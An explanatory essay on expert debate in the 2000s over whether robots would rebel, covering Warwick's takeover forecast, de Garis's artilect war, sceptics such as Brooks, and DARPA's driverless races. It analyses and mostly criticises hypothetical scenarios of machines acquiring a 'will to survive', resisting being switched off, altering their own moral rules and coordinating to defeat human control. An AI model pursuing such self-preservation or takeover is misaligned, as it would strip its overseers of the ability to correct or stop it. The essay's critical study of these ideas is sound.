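# Would Robots Rebel? Expert Opinion in the 2000s and the Case Against an Organised Uprising

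## What a robot uprising would require, and what robots could do in 2000

A robot uprising is hostile action by machines against the people who made or own them, in pursuit of the machines' own aims. The idea comes from fiction, but between the late 1990s and about 2010 researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence argued over it seriously in books, newspapers and public lectures. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England, forecast that machines would take over from people. Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who was trying to build artificial brains, forecast a world war over whether to create superior machines. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Jordan Pollack, a computer scientist at Brandeis University, dismissed such outcomes, as did many of their colleagues.

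Judging between them requires knowing what an uprising would involve and how far the robots of the time were from carrying one out.

### Uprisings, takeovers and accidents

In an organised uprising, many machines coordinate hostile action against people. A single robot that turns on its owner does not qualify, nor does one that hurts someone by mistake. In a takeover, machines come to hold decisive power over human affairs, with or without violence or hostility. A takeover therefore does not require an uprising, and an uprising could fail.

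Autonomy here means a machine's capacity to choose its actions without a human deciding each one. A robotic vacuum cleaner that picks its own path across a carpet is autonomous in this limited sense, but it did not decide that the carpet needed cleaning, and it cannot choose a different task.

Robots can also do harm without an uprising. A factory arm that strikes a worker because a sensor failed has malfunctioned. A person who sends an armed robot to kill someone has misused it, and the hostility is the person's. More slowly, people could hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take any of them back. *Why the future doesn't need us*, by the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000), quotes a description of this process by Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who became the Unabomber. Kaczynski thought that people would drift into dependence on machines, because machines made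 better decisions, until switching them off "would amount to suicide". He did not expect people to give machines power voluntarily, or machines to seize it. Arguments about whether robots might rebel do not address this kind of takeover.

### Five conditions

For an organised uprising to happen and to succeed, five things have to be true together.

1. The machines are capable enough. They can perceive their surroundings, move about, handle objects and plan, all well enough to fight people.
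2. They act autonomously, with no human operator whose refusal would end the matter.
3. They have a reason to oppose their makers. It need not be resentment, and to assume resentment would be anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human motives or feelings to things that may lack them. The reason could be an instrumental goal, meaning something that a machine seeks because it helps with its assigned task, such as staying switched on.
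4. They coordinate with one another.
5. They defeat human attempts to stop them, from the off switch to armed force.

A sceptic has to refute only one of these requirements, and different sceptics chose different ones. Pollack doubted that robots would be capable of an uprising. Brooks argued that people improve robots in small steps and would notice a dangerous tendency long before it mattered, so they would not build a machine with a reason to rebel without realising it. Others asked why a machine would want power, or how machines from different makers would combine. The sceptics reached the same conclusion for different reasons, which matters if one of those reasons stops being true. For example, someone who dismissed an uprising only because robots were clumsy has no argument left once they no longer are.

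How much the conditions depend on one another matters as much as how likely each one is. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five has a 50% chance of coming true and that none affects any other. The chance of all five is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 3%. Now suppose that capability still has a 50% chance, but that once machines are capable enough, each of the other four becomes 90% likely. The chance of all five is then 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 33%.

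The two results can come from the same separate estimates for each condition. If each of the other four conditions is 90% likely with capable machines and 10% likely without them, its overall chance is still 50%. Someone who estimated the conditions one at a time would give the same answers in both cases and could be wrong about the combined probability by a factor of ten.

Much of the dispute is about that dependence. A machine able to plan a campaign against people could presumably also act without instructions, exchange messages with other machines and foresee an attempt to switch it off, which supports the higher figure. But owners might guard a capable machine more closely than a stupid one, and the ability to plan does not by itself give a machine a reason to turn on people. If capability left the third condition at 10% but raised the rest to 90%, the invented total would fall back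 to under 4%.

### The machines of the decade

ASIMO, the robot that looked most like the ones in films, was a two-legged walking machine that Honda (2000) announced in November of that year, fourteen years after it began researching humanoids. It stood 120 cm tall and weighed 43 kg. According to a trade notice, *Honda debuts new humanoid robot "ASIMO"*, Honda chose the height so that the robot could reach light switches and doorknobs, and a person operated it with a portable controller. A year later Honda (2001) offered a version for rental in Japan that could climb stairs, take voice input and guide customers. The 2004 model could run at 3 km/h, slower than most people walk, with both feet off the ground for 0.05 seconds at a time. By November 2011 the top speed was 9 km/h, and the robot could walk for 40 minutes before its power ran out. According to Honda's *About ASIMO*, that model could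 also determine its next behaviour without an operator.

Far more people owned a Roomba, the disc-shaped vacuum cleaner from iRobot, a company Brooks co-founded. In a panel discussion of about 2010, which the magazine Discover published as *The Rise of the Machines Is Not Going as We Expected*, Brooks put sales at five million. The Roomba had the modest autonomy described above and a single button marked "Clean". iRobot also made bomb-disposal robots for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, where they took over work previously done by a soldier in a padded suit. These robots had almost no autonomy, and a soldier steered them. Brooks recalled that when troops complained about the original menus, the company shipped controllers modelled on the Game Boy handheld console, and soldiers mastered 85% of the robot's functions in five minutes.

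Robots in the 2000s also had little means of acting together. Bill Gates (2007), in *A Robot in Every Home*, cited an industry estimate that two million personal robots were in use in 2004 and complained that robots had no standard operating software. Very little of the code from one machine would work in another, so designers usually started from scratch. Gates wanted to change this, and Microsoft was developing tools to do so. He looked forward to networked robots mapping the seafloor or planting crops together.

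The best public test of autonomy was a pair of desert races that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, organised for driverless vehicles. The first, on 13 March 2004, offered $1 million to the fastest vehicle to cover 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours, an average of nearly 15 mph. The human winner of the latest Baja 1000 off-road race averaged just over 50 mph on harder ground, according to Popular Science's *DARPA's Debacle in the Desert* (2004).

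Fifteen driverless vehicles qualified for DARPA's 2004 Grand Challenge. Two withdrew before the start, and none came close to finishing. The agency's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) describes how each one failed. The leader, a converted Humvee named Sandstorm from a Carnegie Mellon team, left the track on a mountain switchback after 7.4 miles and got stuck on a bank of earth. A rock the size of a football stopped another vehicle. One rolled over at its first right-angled turn, one drove through a fence and could not get back, and one circled the wrong way in the starting area. Sandstorm also had more human help than the word "driverless" suggests. A Scientific American reporter watched 14 "route editors" go over every metre of the course that morning to set the vehicle's speeds and directions.

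Nineteen months later DARPA ran the race again, over a different course of 132 miles and with twice the prize money. According to DARPA's *Report to Congress* (2006), five of the 23 finalists completed the course, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won at an average of 19.1 mph. Twenty-one of the finalists went at least eight miles, farther than any vehicle had gone in 2004. According to Scientific American's *Robot Race Backgrounder*, the result surprised some veteran roboticists, who had expected the challenge to go unmet for years.

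| | March 2004 | October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Course length | 142 miles | 132 miles |
| Vehicles in the final field | 15 (2 withdrew) | 23 |
| Vehicles that covered the full course | 0 | 5 |
| Greatest distance | 7.4 miles | 132 miles |
| Winner's average speed | no winner | 19.1 mph |

The races weaken any dismissal of an uprising that rests only on what robots could not yet do, because experts in the field had misjudged how far robots would advance in the next two years. They give less support to the idea of an uprising itself. Stanley chose its own steering and speed, but it had no goal of its own and followed a route that DARPA had supplied two hours before the start. DARPA staff followed every vehicle and could halt it at any time with a wireless emergency stop.

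Brooks measured progress by how far a robot could travel in six hours without human intervention. The distance rose from 20 metres in 1979 to 2,000 metres in 1992 and about 200 kilometres in the race of 2005, which makes thirteen doublings in 26 years. Distance overstates robots' overall progress, though, and in the same discussion Brooks named four abilities they still lacked: a two-year-old's recognition of objects, a four-year-old's language, a six-year-old's dexterity and the social understanding of a child of eight or nine. Gates gave a more basic example, that a robot could have great trouble telling an open door from a window.

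### Why the question was in the press

Newspapers had little reason to ask about a revolt by machines like these, but they had an old story to draw on. In 1920 the Czech playwright Karel Čapek wrote "R.U.R." (Rossum's Universal Robots), taking the word "robot" from the Czech for forced labour. In the play, artificial workers grow more capable, turn on the people who use them and kill most of humanity. Čapek's workers meet every condition on the list, including anger. Later writers used the plot so often that by 2000 many people thought of it when a scientist said that robots might be dangerous.

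Joy's essay, published in the April 2000 issue of Wired, made the subject more respectable because he was co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer maker. His argument about robots begins with Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve at an exponential rate. Joy had expected the trend to end around 2010, but recent work on molecular electronics persuaded him that it could continue for another 30 years. On that trend, machines in 2030 would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 (a doubling every eighteen months). He thought this made an intelligent robot possible by that date, and that from there it was "only a small step to a robot species", meaning robots that make evolved copies of themselves.

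Joy took his account of what would happen next from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, who compared people to the marsupials of South America, which mostly died out after better-adapted mammals arrived from the north. In Moravec's version, robot industries compete with one another for matter, energy and space until people cannot afford to live. This is not quite an uprising, because the robots need not be hostile to anyone. Joy's larger fear was self-replication, in engineered organisms and microscopic machines as well as in robots. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work, a policy he called relinquishment.

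The weak step in the argument is the one from computing power to intelligence. Joy partly admitted this when he wrote that in all his years of designing software and chips he had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine, and that people tend to overestimate their design abilities. This is a reason to doubt both that anyone would build an intelligent robot by 2030 and that the robot would behave as its builders intended.

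Joy's essay drew much attention. John Markoff (2000) reported on it the day the magazine went on sale, and by July Sid Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership, mentioned a CNN segment and "a lot of buzz". The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) complained that sensationalists had seized on the Kaczynski quotation when Joy's main concern was destructive self-replication. Two researchers, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, accused Joy of tunnel vision for leaving out the social factors that shape a technology, though in *The Invisible Future* they granted that he was "clearly no Luddite".

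Films kept the subject in view. "A.I. Artificial Intelligence" came out in 2001, followed by a third "Terminator" and two sequels to "The Matrix" in 2003. In "I, Robot" (2004), a central computer sends household robots against their owners. However, *The robot menace*, a personal blog post, pointed out that good robots prevail in "A.I.", "I, Robot" and the later "Transformers".

In late 2005 Daniel Wilson, who was finishing a doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon, published a comic manual, "How to Survive a Robot Uprising". He told Cornelia Dean (2006), in *If Robots Ever Get Too Smart, He'll Know How to Stop Them*, that he wrote it out of annoyance at films in which the robots are always evil. Dean contrasted him with Joy, whom she quoted as fearing "the further perfection of pure evil" from robotics. Joy had written "extreme evil" six years earlier, and he was describing the power that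 new technologies would give to extreme individuals. Dean's article presented his warning about misuse by people as part of "the robot menace".

Wilson took his scenarios from fiction and asked working roboticists how plausible they were. His adviser's laboratory debated how tall a walking robot could be, settled on about the height of a telephone pole, and then discussed how to bring one down. Much of his advice was technically sound. Readers could defeat speech recognition by changing their accent or standing near a noise, and could lose a driverless vehicle by driving in circles. Wilson explained that he had looked for the places "where researchers are working very hard". His defences were therefore a fair list of what robots did badly in 2005, and each would stop working once researchers solved the problem it exploited.

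## Kevin Warwick's case that machines would take over

Kevin Warwick left school at 16 to become an apprentice at British Telecom, went to university at 22 and was a professor at Reading ten years later. He set out his forecast in "March of the Machines: Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World", a book for general readers that went on sale on 6 March 1997. A slightly revised edition appeared as "In the Mind of the Machine", and the University of Illinois Press reissued the book under its original title in August 2004.

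Warwick predicted that machines would take over and treat humans cruelly. In *Come in humans, your time is up*, an article published the day after the book, Warwick (1997) told readers to be ready for a life of slavery, with human farms and perhaps human pets. According to *In the Mind of the Machine*, Andrew's (1999) review of the revised edition for the journal Kybernetes, Warwick also suggested that machines could hunt people for sport or stage gladiatorial combats.

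### The premises

Warwick argued that machine intelligence is not limited to the human level, because a brain has little room to grow while engineers can keep adding to a machine or a network. In Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999), he said that computers already surpassed people in arithmetic, speed, memory and logic, and that machines could sense ultrasound, ultraviolet and X-rays. He thought machines would get ahead because of their differences from people, and he did not claim that they would have human-like thought or consciousness.

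People would build such machines because automation is profitable. Trading networks, for example, have to act fast, so their owners leave out human checks. Warwick conceded that a network that could not act on the physical world could take over only banking, the stock exchange and trade.

Warwick argued that machines would gain physical force through an arms race. He imagined a defence system that responds to an attack by launching missiles or pilotless fighters without human involvement. An intelligent system might decide to fire first, particularly if the enemy had one too, and the more intelligent system would win. Each country would therefore have a reason to remove people from the decision, whatever it thought of the risk.

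None of this gives a machine a reason to resist its owners. Warwick relied on a kind of natural selection to explain why one might. Machines need not start out intending to take over. If some can modify themselves, and a few happen to change toward a "will to survive", those few will be harder to switch off and so will tend to be the ones still running. (The later argument from instrumental goals reaches a similar result without selection.) In Andrew's account of the book, the most likely candidates were trading networks and autonomous weapons such as cruise missiles.

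Warwick's last premise was that humans rule over other animals because they are more intelligent, since many animals are stronger or faster. He argued that machines more intelligent than people would rule them in the same way, and people's treatment of animals gave him no reason to expect kindness.

Warwick argued that people would depend on the machines too heavily to switch them off. A country that shut down its automatic defences, for example, would be open to attack. Swain (1998) reports in *The latest in silicon implants*, a profile for a British higher-education newspaper, that Warwick cited the internet and the stock market's computers as machines that nobody could switch off any more, and thought that machines had already taken over in many ways.

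Of the five conditions for an organised uprising, Warwick therefore discussed capability, autonomy, motive and the failure of human defences, but said much less about coordination. He wrote about machines as if they formed one side, yet in his own example of automated war, two countries' machines fight each other.

### What the Reading robots did

Part of Warwick's evidence came from the "Seven Dwarfs", a group of robots in his own laboratory. Each had three wheels, measured about six inches square and carried a small computer. *Robot Teachers*, a University at Buffalo report by Goldbaum, describes how they worked. Four ultrasonic sensors measured the distance to nearby objects. The designers gave each robot two rules, that it is good to go forward and good to move away from objects, and the robot learned by trial and error to get around a pen without hitting the walls. Some of the robots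 could also follow one another in a line or look for a recharging station.

In *Behaviour and learning in completely autonomous mobile robots*, Warwick, Kelly and colleagues (1995) used "completely autonomous" to mean that the robots had no cable to a power supply or an outside computer, which is also true of many toys, and that nobody steered them by radio.

In the best-known experiment, a robot in Reading named Bashful taught one in Buffalo named Happy. Bashful's signals went by radio to a computer, across the internet and by radio again to Happy, which stood still while it received them. Happy then moved erratically at first but soon avoided the cardboard wall around it. At one point it began bumping into the wall, perhaps because of a slippery floor or dust on its wheels, and adapted by slowing down. The two robots then swapped roles. Switching off a robot erased everything it had learned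 from the other.

The experiment earned a place in the Guinness book of records. Warwick told Salon that he had no idea why, but he thought the result important because it showed that robots "aren't just programmed to do what you want them to do". Nobody had written out Happy's route, so the common reassurance that machines do only what their programmers tell them was wrong about the details of behaviour. But the designers had chosen both of the robot's aims, and learning only made it better at pursuing them. The experiment provides no evidence that a machine could acquire an aim of its own, such as surviving against its owner's wishes. The publisher of Warwick's *March of the Machines* (2004) nevertheless advertised robots that "behave as they wish with regard to human beings".

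Andrew says the book acknowledged the enormous gap between these robots and a human-level machine. Warwick argued that the gap would close by comparing robots with animals. He said they already had the brain power of insects, would soon have that of cats, and would then overtake people. J. Mark Bishop, a former colleague of Warwick's at Reading, disputed this kind of reasoning in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*. He drew on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who used the term "first step fallacy" for the assumption that early progress will continue all the way to the goal. A monkey gets a little nearer the moon by climbing a tree, but it can never reach the moon that way.

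DARPA's desert races showed that early steps sometimes lead to further progress. The races tested the same task twice under similar conditions, and the improvement was plain. The Seven Dwarfs provided no comparable measurements of progress towards language or planning. Andrew valued them for a different reason: building real machines exposes difficulties that computer simulations hide.

The behaviour of another Reading robot supported his point. Rogerr, a waist-high metal dome on wheels, was supposed to follow Warwick around a half-marathon by tracking an infrared pack at his waist. At the starting whistle it set off in the opposite direction and fell over a kerb, because infrared light from the sun had interfered with its tracking.

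### Fifteen years or fifty

Warwick gave several timelines for his forecast. In the shortest, he reportedly told the annual conference of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that robots could be as intelligent as humans within 15 years and could decide to destroy the human race soon after. Tech Monitor, a technology news service, relayed this from a Daily Telegraph report of the talk.

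The notice is undated, but the talk was probably the one Connor (1995) covered in *Machines 'could take over planet'*, published in The Independent on 11 September 1995. Connor reported much longer timescales, saying that a computer able to match some human thinking abilities would arrive within 50 years and that an intelligent "life form" could begin to take over by the end of the twenty-first century.

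If both reporters heard the same talk, both may have reported it correctly. According to the jacket of the 1997 book, robots would be more intelligent than humans in "ten to 50 years". If Warwick gave a similar range in the talk, one journalist could have printed the lower figure and the other the higher.

| Forecast made | What was to happen | Date due |
|---|---|---|
| Probably September 1995 (Tech Monitor) | Robots could match human intelligence | 2010 |
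| September 1995 (Connor) | A computer matches some human thinking abilities | 2045 |
| 1997 (book jacket) | Robots have the brain power of cats | 2002 |
| 1997 (book jacket) | Robots are more intelligent than humans | 2007 to 2047 |
| October 1999 (Salon) | Computer brains roughly equal human brains in power | 2019 to 2029 |

If the forecast dates from 1995, its 15 years ended in 2010, and no robot had come close to fulfilling it. At about that time, Brooks was still saying that robots lacked basic abilities of young children. The forecast about cats also failed, as far as anyone can test it. Two years after its deadline, some vehicles in DARPA's first race failed at obstacles that a cat would have walked around.

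Warwick's defenders could point out that he said only that robots "could" match people by then, but on that reading the forecast cannot be refuted. The longer periods he gave have not yet ended. The missed date is good evidence that he misjudged the pace of the field, but it is weaker evidence against his premise that machine intelligence has no upper limit, because that premise sets no date.

### Becoming a cyborg

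Warwick had already suggested a defence in the 1995 talk, when he warned that people would fall behind unless they found ways of "clipping extra power on to our brains". By his book "QI: The Quest for Intelligence" (2000), he saw this as the only hope. *Slaves of the machines* (2000), a review by the journalist Sian Griffiths in Times Higher Education, quotes his claim that people had lived by the sword of intelligence in their dealings with other creatures and would die by it "in the hands of robots". To escape, they would have to become cyborgs, combining the abilities of computers and human brains in one body. "I, Cyborg" (2002) is his account of trying to start the process on himself.

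In August 1998 a doctor placed a 23 mm glass capsule containing a radio transponder under the skin of Warwick's arm. For nine days, sensors in his department's doorways detected it as he passed, and a computer opened doors, turned on lights and greeted him by name. Warwick wanted to test whether an implant could exchange information with a computer. He also reported feeling close to the computer. Colton (2000), writing in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree* for a British AI society that publicly opposed Warwick, remarked that a badge on his shirt would have had the same effect. This is true of the doors and lights, since the capsule was not connected to Warwick's nerves.

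For the second implant, on 14 March 2002, surgeons attached an array of 100 hair-thin electrodes to the median nerve of Warwick's left arm. Otto (2008) describes the results in *Dreaming of Cyborgs, Sex, and Catastrophe*. Signals from the nerve controlled a robot and an articulated hand. Ultrasonic sensors on a baseball cap also sent a buzz into the nerve when Warwick approached an object, and after six weeks of practice he could use them to find his way around the laboratory.

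On 10 June 2002, after Warwick's wife Irena had received her own implant, the couple exchanged pulses of current in what Otto calls a kind of rudimentary Morse code. Warwick received many pulses in quick succession and guessed that Irena was having fun, but he admits in the book that she was in pain.

The experiments showed that a person can operate a machine through a nerve and learn to use a crude new sense. Both abilities could help people who have had strokes or lost limbs. But Warwick's defence depends on making people more intelligent, and nothing he did improved his memory, reasoning or speed of thought. Otto could not see how the baseball cap would lead to "thinking in many dimensions", which Warwick listed among the realistic benefits.

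The defence is also hard to reconcile with his own premises. If machines can grow without limit and brains cannot, the brain will be the slowest part of any cyborg, and a machine without one will overtake the cyborg. Warwick also told Salon that a cyborg's "values and judgment will change". Anyone who declined the implants would then live alongside a more intelligent group with different values, and that group would rule, by Warwick's account of dominance. In a later essay that Otto quotes, he asked what the problem would be if such people became a subspecies. De Garis also expected people to divide, but over whether to build superior machines.

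### Objections to the premises

Bishop argued that machines could not match the whole of the human mind because computers lack consciousness, genuine understanding and mathematical insight. His points about consciousness and understanding do not weaken Warwick's forecast, because it depended on what machines could do, and Warwick had already granted that they might never be conscious as people are.

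Mathematical insight is an ability, so that part of the objection does address Warwick's argument. It rests on an argument that the physicist Roger Penrose drew from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. For any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, there is a true statement that the system cannot prove. Penrose held that a mathematician can still see that the statement is true, and so must be doing something that no computer running such a system can do. Bishop acknowledged that the argument had many vocal critics. One difficulty is that the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent, which may be impossible for a system complicated enough to model a mind. Even if Penrose is right, a machine could presumably win a war without this kind of insight.

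Warwick called people who believed in permanent human superiority arrogant, according to a December 2000 profile in Times Higher Education. That charge is no reason to expect superior machines soon. Andrew's more modest objection was about pace. He thought Warwick underestimated how far biological adaptation exceeded anything machines had yet shown, and he doubted that evolution in a computer's simplified world revealed much about evolution in the real one.

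John Durant, who reviewed "March of the Machines" for the New Statesman in April 1997, objected that computers were expressions of human power: "we use the machines; they don't use us". Warwick would reply that people had come to depend on them. That is true of the stock market's computers, but it does not put them in charge, any more than people's dependence on the electricity grid puts the grid in charge. Dependence makes a machine harder to switch off, but the machine would still need a reason to act against its owners.

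Durant also caught Warwick finding such reasons where there were none. In 1996 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match. Warwick wrote that the computer had let Kasparov win after showing him who was the better player. Durant could not tell how seriously Warwick meant this. If he did mean it, it is plain anthropomorphism and makes his judgement about a machine's "will to survive" harder to trust.

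Bishop asked why a robot that could not form its own goals would set out to subjugate mankind, unless an engineer had programmed it to. This does not quite answer the argument from selection. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without forming any goal, because the resistant ones survive. A better reply is that owners also select, since they decide which machines to copy, and a machine that resists being switched off is a bad product. Farmers have bred animals for docility in the same way. Warwick's argument works only if machines could change and copy themselves faster than people could remove the troublesome ones, or where people could not see them.

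Warwick's premise about weapons held up best. Andrew listed the use of machines in human conflicts among the serious dangers short of a takeover. Bishop, who served as an expert on a committee campaigning for robot arms control, feared that two robot armies facing each other across a border could turn a minor incident into a catastrophe. To show how quickly automatic systems can escalate, he cited two competing pricing programs on Amazon that raised the price of an out-of-print book about flies to $23,698,655.93 in April 2011. Bishop called this sort of failure "artificial stupidity". It requires neither great intelligence nor a will to survive, so it supports Warwick's fear of autonomous weapons but not his forecast that machines would come to rule.

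### From "more intelligent" to "dominant"

In 2000 the Edinburgh roboticist Chris Malcolm set up a web page, *Why robots won't rule the world*, with arguments against the idea that robots or other superintelligent machines would replace people as the dominant form of life. Newspapers, television and popular science magazines had publicised the idea widely. Malcolm thought it silly and was surprised that so many well-educated people took it seriously.

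Andrew criticised the conclusion that Warwick drew from the premise that the more intelligent side dominates. Warwick's argument is persuasive only if the meaning of "intelligent" changes partway through. Andrew noticed that Warwick mostly equated intelligence with the power to dominate. This makes the premise true by definition, but Warwick would then have to show that machines were gaining power over people, and their superiority at arithmetic and chess does not show this. If intelligence instead means skill at such tasks, machines were certainly gaining it, but Warwick had given little reason to think that such skill brings dominance.

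"QI" made the difficulty worse. In it, Warwick described intelligence as "a complex multi-dimensional facility" and proposed a test that people could adjust to their own specifications. That is a sensible criticism of IQ scores. But if intelligence has many dimensions and no agreed way of weighing them, there may be no single point at which machines become more intelligent than people. Anyone predicting a takeover also has to say which dimensions lead to power.

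Warwick's main evidence was a single case, human rule over other animals, and his 1997 article included a counterexample. If someone were born with 1,000 times normal human brain power, he wrote, the rest of us could get rid of that person by weighing them down with concrete and dropping them into the Thames at night. He meant to show that the threat would come from machines rather than biology, but the example also shows that a vastly more intelligent being can lose to less intelligent ones who outnumber it and control its surroundings. If machines escaped the same fate, it would be because they were numerous, spread across networks and hard to do without. Those are claims about how people deploy machines, and they need separate evidence.

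Andrew also thought that Warwick was wrong to compare machines with unaided human brains. A rebellious machine would face people working with all the machines that had stayed loyal, so he found a takeover "rather less likely". Two Russian reviewers, V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva, made the same point in the journal Human Physiology in 2000, and Bishop later argued that a person working with an AI system would always be more powerful than the system alone. Bishop's argument holds only while the person contributes something the system lacks. Andrew's is stronger because loyal machines could do most of the fighting, but it assumes that a large share of machines would stay loyal.

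Even if machines did become dominant, slavery would not follow. People keep farm animals for food and labour, but Warwick expected machines to be better than people at everything, in which case they would gain nothing from human workers. But machines with no use for people might also have no reason to leave them any land or energy, which was roughly Moravec's forecast.

Andrew concluded that Warwick was "jumping the gun" in expecting an imminent and deliberate takeover, but he still thought the warning worth hearing. He wrote that people can persist in a disastrous course while nominally in control, and that intelligent machines could help them follow it faster. His example of over-dependence was the millennium bug, a fault that many people expected to disable computers at the start of 2000.

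## Hugo de Garis's forecast of a war over intelligent machines

Hugo de Garis also predicted disaster, but he forecast a war between two groups of humans. The Cosmists want to build machines vastly more intelligent than any person, which he called artilects, short for "artificial intellects". The Terrans fear that artilects might one day exterminate humanity, and are willing to kill to stop the Cosmists from building them. That fear starts the war before any advanced artilects exist.

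In an undated interview with Bruno Bayley for the technology site Motherboard, de Garis said "I reject the Terminator scenario", meaning a war of humans against machines. He thought people would see that danger and become alarmed before the machines became really intelligent. The war he forecast therefore requires only that enough people believe artilects are possible and dangerous, not any of the five conditions for an organised uprising. The clumsiness of robots in 2000 does not refute his forecast, because the forecast depends mostly on how people behave when a technology frightens them.

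### From a conference to a war

De Garis developed the idea over two decades. In the AI Magazine article *What If AI Succeeds?*, de Garis (1989) predicted that within a generation computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has real ones, and that within two generations researchers would know how to use them in brainlike ways. The central question in world politics would then be which species should be dominant, and he called for a world conference to discuss it. At about the same time, he considered sending the Cosmists to a distant planet to build their artilects, but he recognized that the artilects might come back.

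By February 1998 de Garis was predicting "major warfare" between the two groups. He made the prediction in a CNN report from Davos, in which Warwick agreed that thinking robots could be dangerous. Molloy (2001) reposted the report to a mailing list in *ROBOT*. De Garis (2001) set out the full argument in a book manuscript, *The Artilect War*. A literary agent had called an earlier draft "fantastical" and hard to sell. De Garis wanted the philosopher Peter Singer to write about the ethics of artilects. Singer told him that he could not decide where de Garis's ideas fell between "total flake" and "genius ahead of his time". The book came out in 2005, and in 2008 de Garis condensed it into a conference paper with the same title.

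### The size of an artilect

De Garis began with hardware. He estimated that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections, and that each connection carries at most 10 bits per second, for a total of at most about 10¹⁶ bits per second.

To estimate the artilect's processing speed, he extended Moore's law to about 2020, when he expected engineers to store one bit on a single atom. A handheld object contains about 10²⁴ atoms. The 2008 paper estimates that if each atom can switch in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), the object can process roughly 10⁴⁰ bits per second.

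| | Bits per second | Multiple of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Hand-held artilect | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁴ |
| Asteroid-sized artilect | 10⁵² | 10³⁶ |

De Garis (2001), in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, put the asteroid's computing speed at 10⁵⁵, although the number of atoms and the switching speed he gave multiply to 10⁵¹. The discrepancy hardly affects the argument, since either figure is far larger than the brain's.

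Heat is a more serious difficulty. De Garis told Nason (2007), in *Hugo de Garis*, that ordinary circuits produce heat because they destroy information, as when a common component takes in two bits and puts out one. A solid block of such circuits would generate heat throughout its volume but lose it only through its surface, so a large enough block would melt or explode. He therefore relied on reversible computing, which destroys no information. The physics is sound, but engineers would still have to build such a machine, and by the end of 2020 no memory chip on the market stored a bit on one atom.

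### Why the Terrans would strike first

De Garis claimed only that nobody could rule out hostile artilects. He thought they would be too complex to design, so engineers would have to evolve them and could not predict how they would behave. An artilect might also alter itself, including any moral rules its builders had given it. It might think of people as people think of mosquitoes. Or it might remove the oxygen from the air to protect its circuits, and kill everyone without meaning to. He conceded that artilects might respect humans as their parents, but replied that the Terrans would not risk human survival on it.

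He also thought that nobody would voluntarily stop building intelligent machines. He expected artificial brains to become the world's largest industry, and he expected the United States and China each to fear falling behind the other in robot soldiers.

In the 2008 paper, the conflict starts when people notice that their household robots get more intelligent every year. Political parties form around the issue. Extremists assassinate the heads of brain-building companies and set fire to robot factories. The Terrans know they cannot wait, because artilects, once built, could defeat any attack. They seize the world government, which de Garis expected to exist by mid-century. They then begin killing Cosmists by the million, which they consider justified to save billions. The Cosmists have followed the Terrans' arguments and are armed and ready to fight.

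### Billions of dead

De Garis predicted that the war would cause "gigadeath", meaning billions of deaths. He got the figure by extending a graph of deaths in major wars: 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second.

The arithmetic works if the growth is exponential. On his numbers, the death toll rose by a factor of 50 to 100 in the 130 years from 1815 to 1945. The same growth over the next 130 years would put it between 2.5 billion and 10 billion in 2075.

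But the graph has only three points, and de Garis chose them. He left out the Taiping Rebellion in China (1850–1864), which by common estimates killed at least 20 million people, as many as he gave for the First World War. Including it makes the nineteenth century look much less peaceful and the line much less steep. The graph also provides no evidence that people would fight over artilects, because de Garis described gigadeath as the typical toll of a major war late in the twenty-first century, whatever its cause.

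### The CAM-Brain Machine

De Garis made these predictions while trying to build an artificial brain himself. His method came from his doctoral research in Brussels, which he describes in the manuscript. He worked with neural networks, in which simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, pass signals to one another through connections of different strengths. His networks had 16 units, each connected to itself and to every other unit, and he wrote the 256 connection strengths as a string of 2,048 ones and zeros.

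He used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection, to find good strings. The computer generated perhaps 100 random strings, built a network from each and used each network's signals to move a pair of stick legs on a screen. It kept and copied the strings whose legs walked farthest, altered a few digits at random, swapped sections between pairs of strings and repeated the test. After hundreds of rounds the legs could walk. De Garis then evolved separate networks for the different movements of a simulated four-legged creature named Lizzy. He concluded that a large enough collection of such networks, which he called modules, would deserve to be called an artificial brain.

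De Garis's computer slowed noticeably after about a dozen modules. In 1992 an engineer told him about chips that users can rewire by sending a string of bits. De Garis saw that he could evolve that string directly and test each circuit at hardware speed. The following year he joined a laboratory in Kyoto and announced that he would build a brain with a billion artificial neurons by 2001. His own design was too complicated for the chips, but in 1996 a student, Felix Gers, produced a simpler one. Michael Korkin, an engineer in Colorado, built the machine.

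The CAM-Brain Machine (CAM stands for "cellular automata machine", after the grid of simple cells in which the networks grew) could evolve a module of about 1,000 neurons in a few seconds. It could hold 64,000 modules, or 75 million neurons, but people would have to connect the modules by hand. De Garis said it had the processing capacity of 10,000 personal computers. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew him a little, limited the comparison to computers working on this one task in his profile *Hugo de Garis*. De Garis gave the price as $500,000 and Goertzel as $400,000. Korkin built four of the machines, which needed a chip that its manufacturer had stopped making.

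Goertzel admired the machine but thought its main limitation was that people had to specify exactly which output the network should give for each input. That is possible for a task like detecting whether a line is moving up or down, but much learning, such as learning to deal with other people, has no list of correct outputs. Even on small tasks, some modules never evolved properly, and de Garis called the process a "black art".

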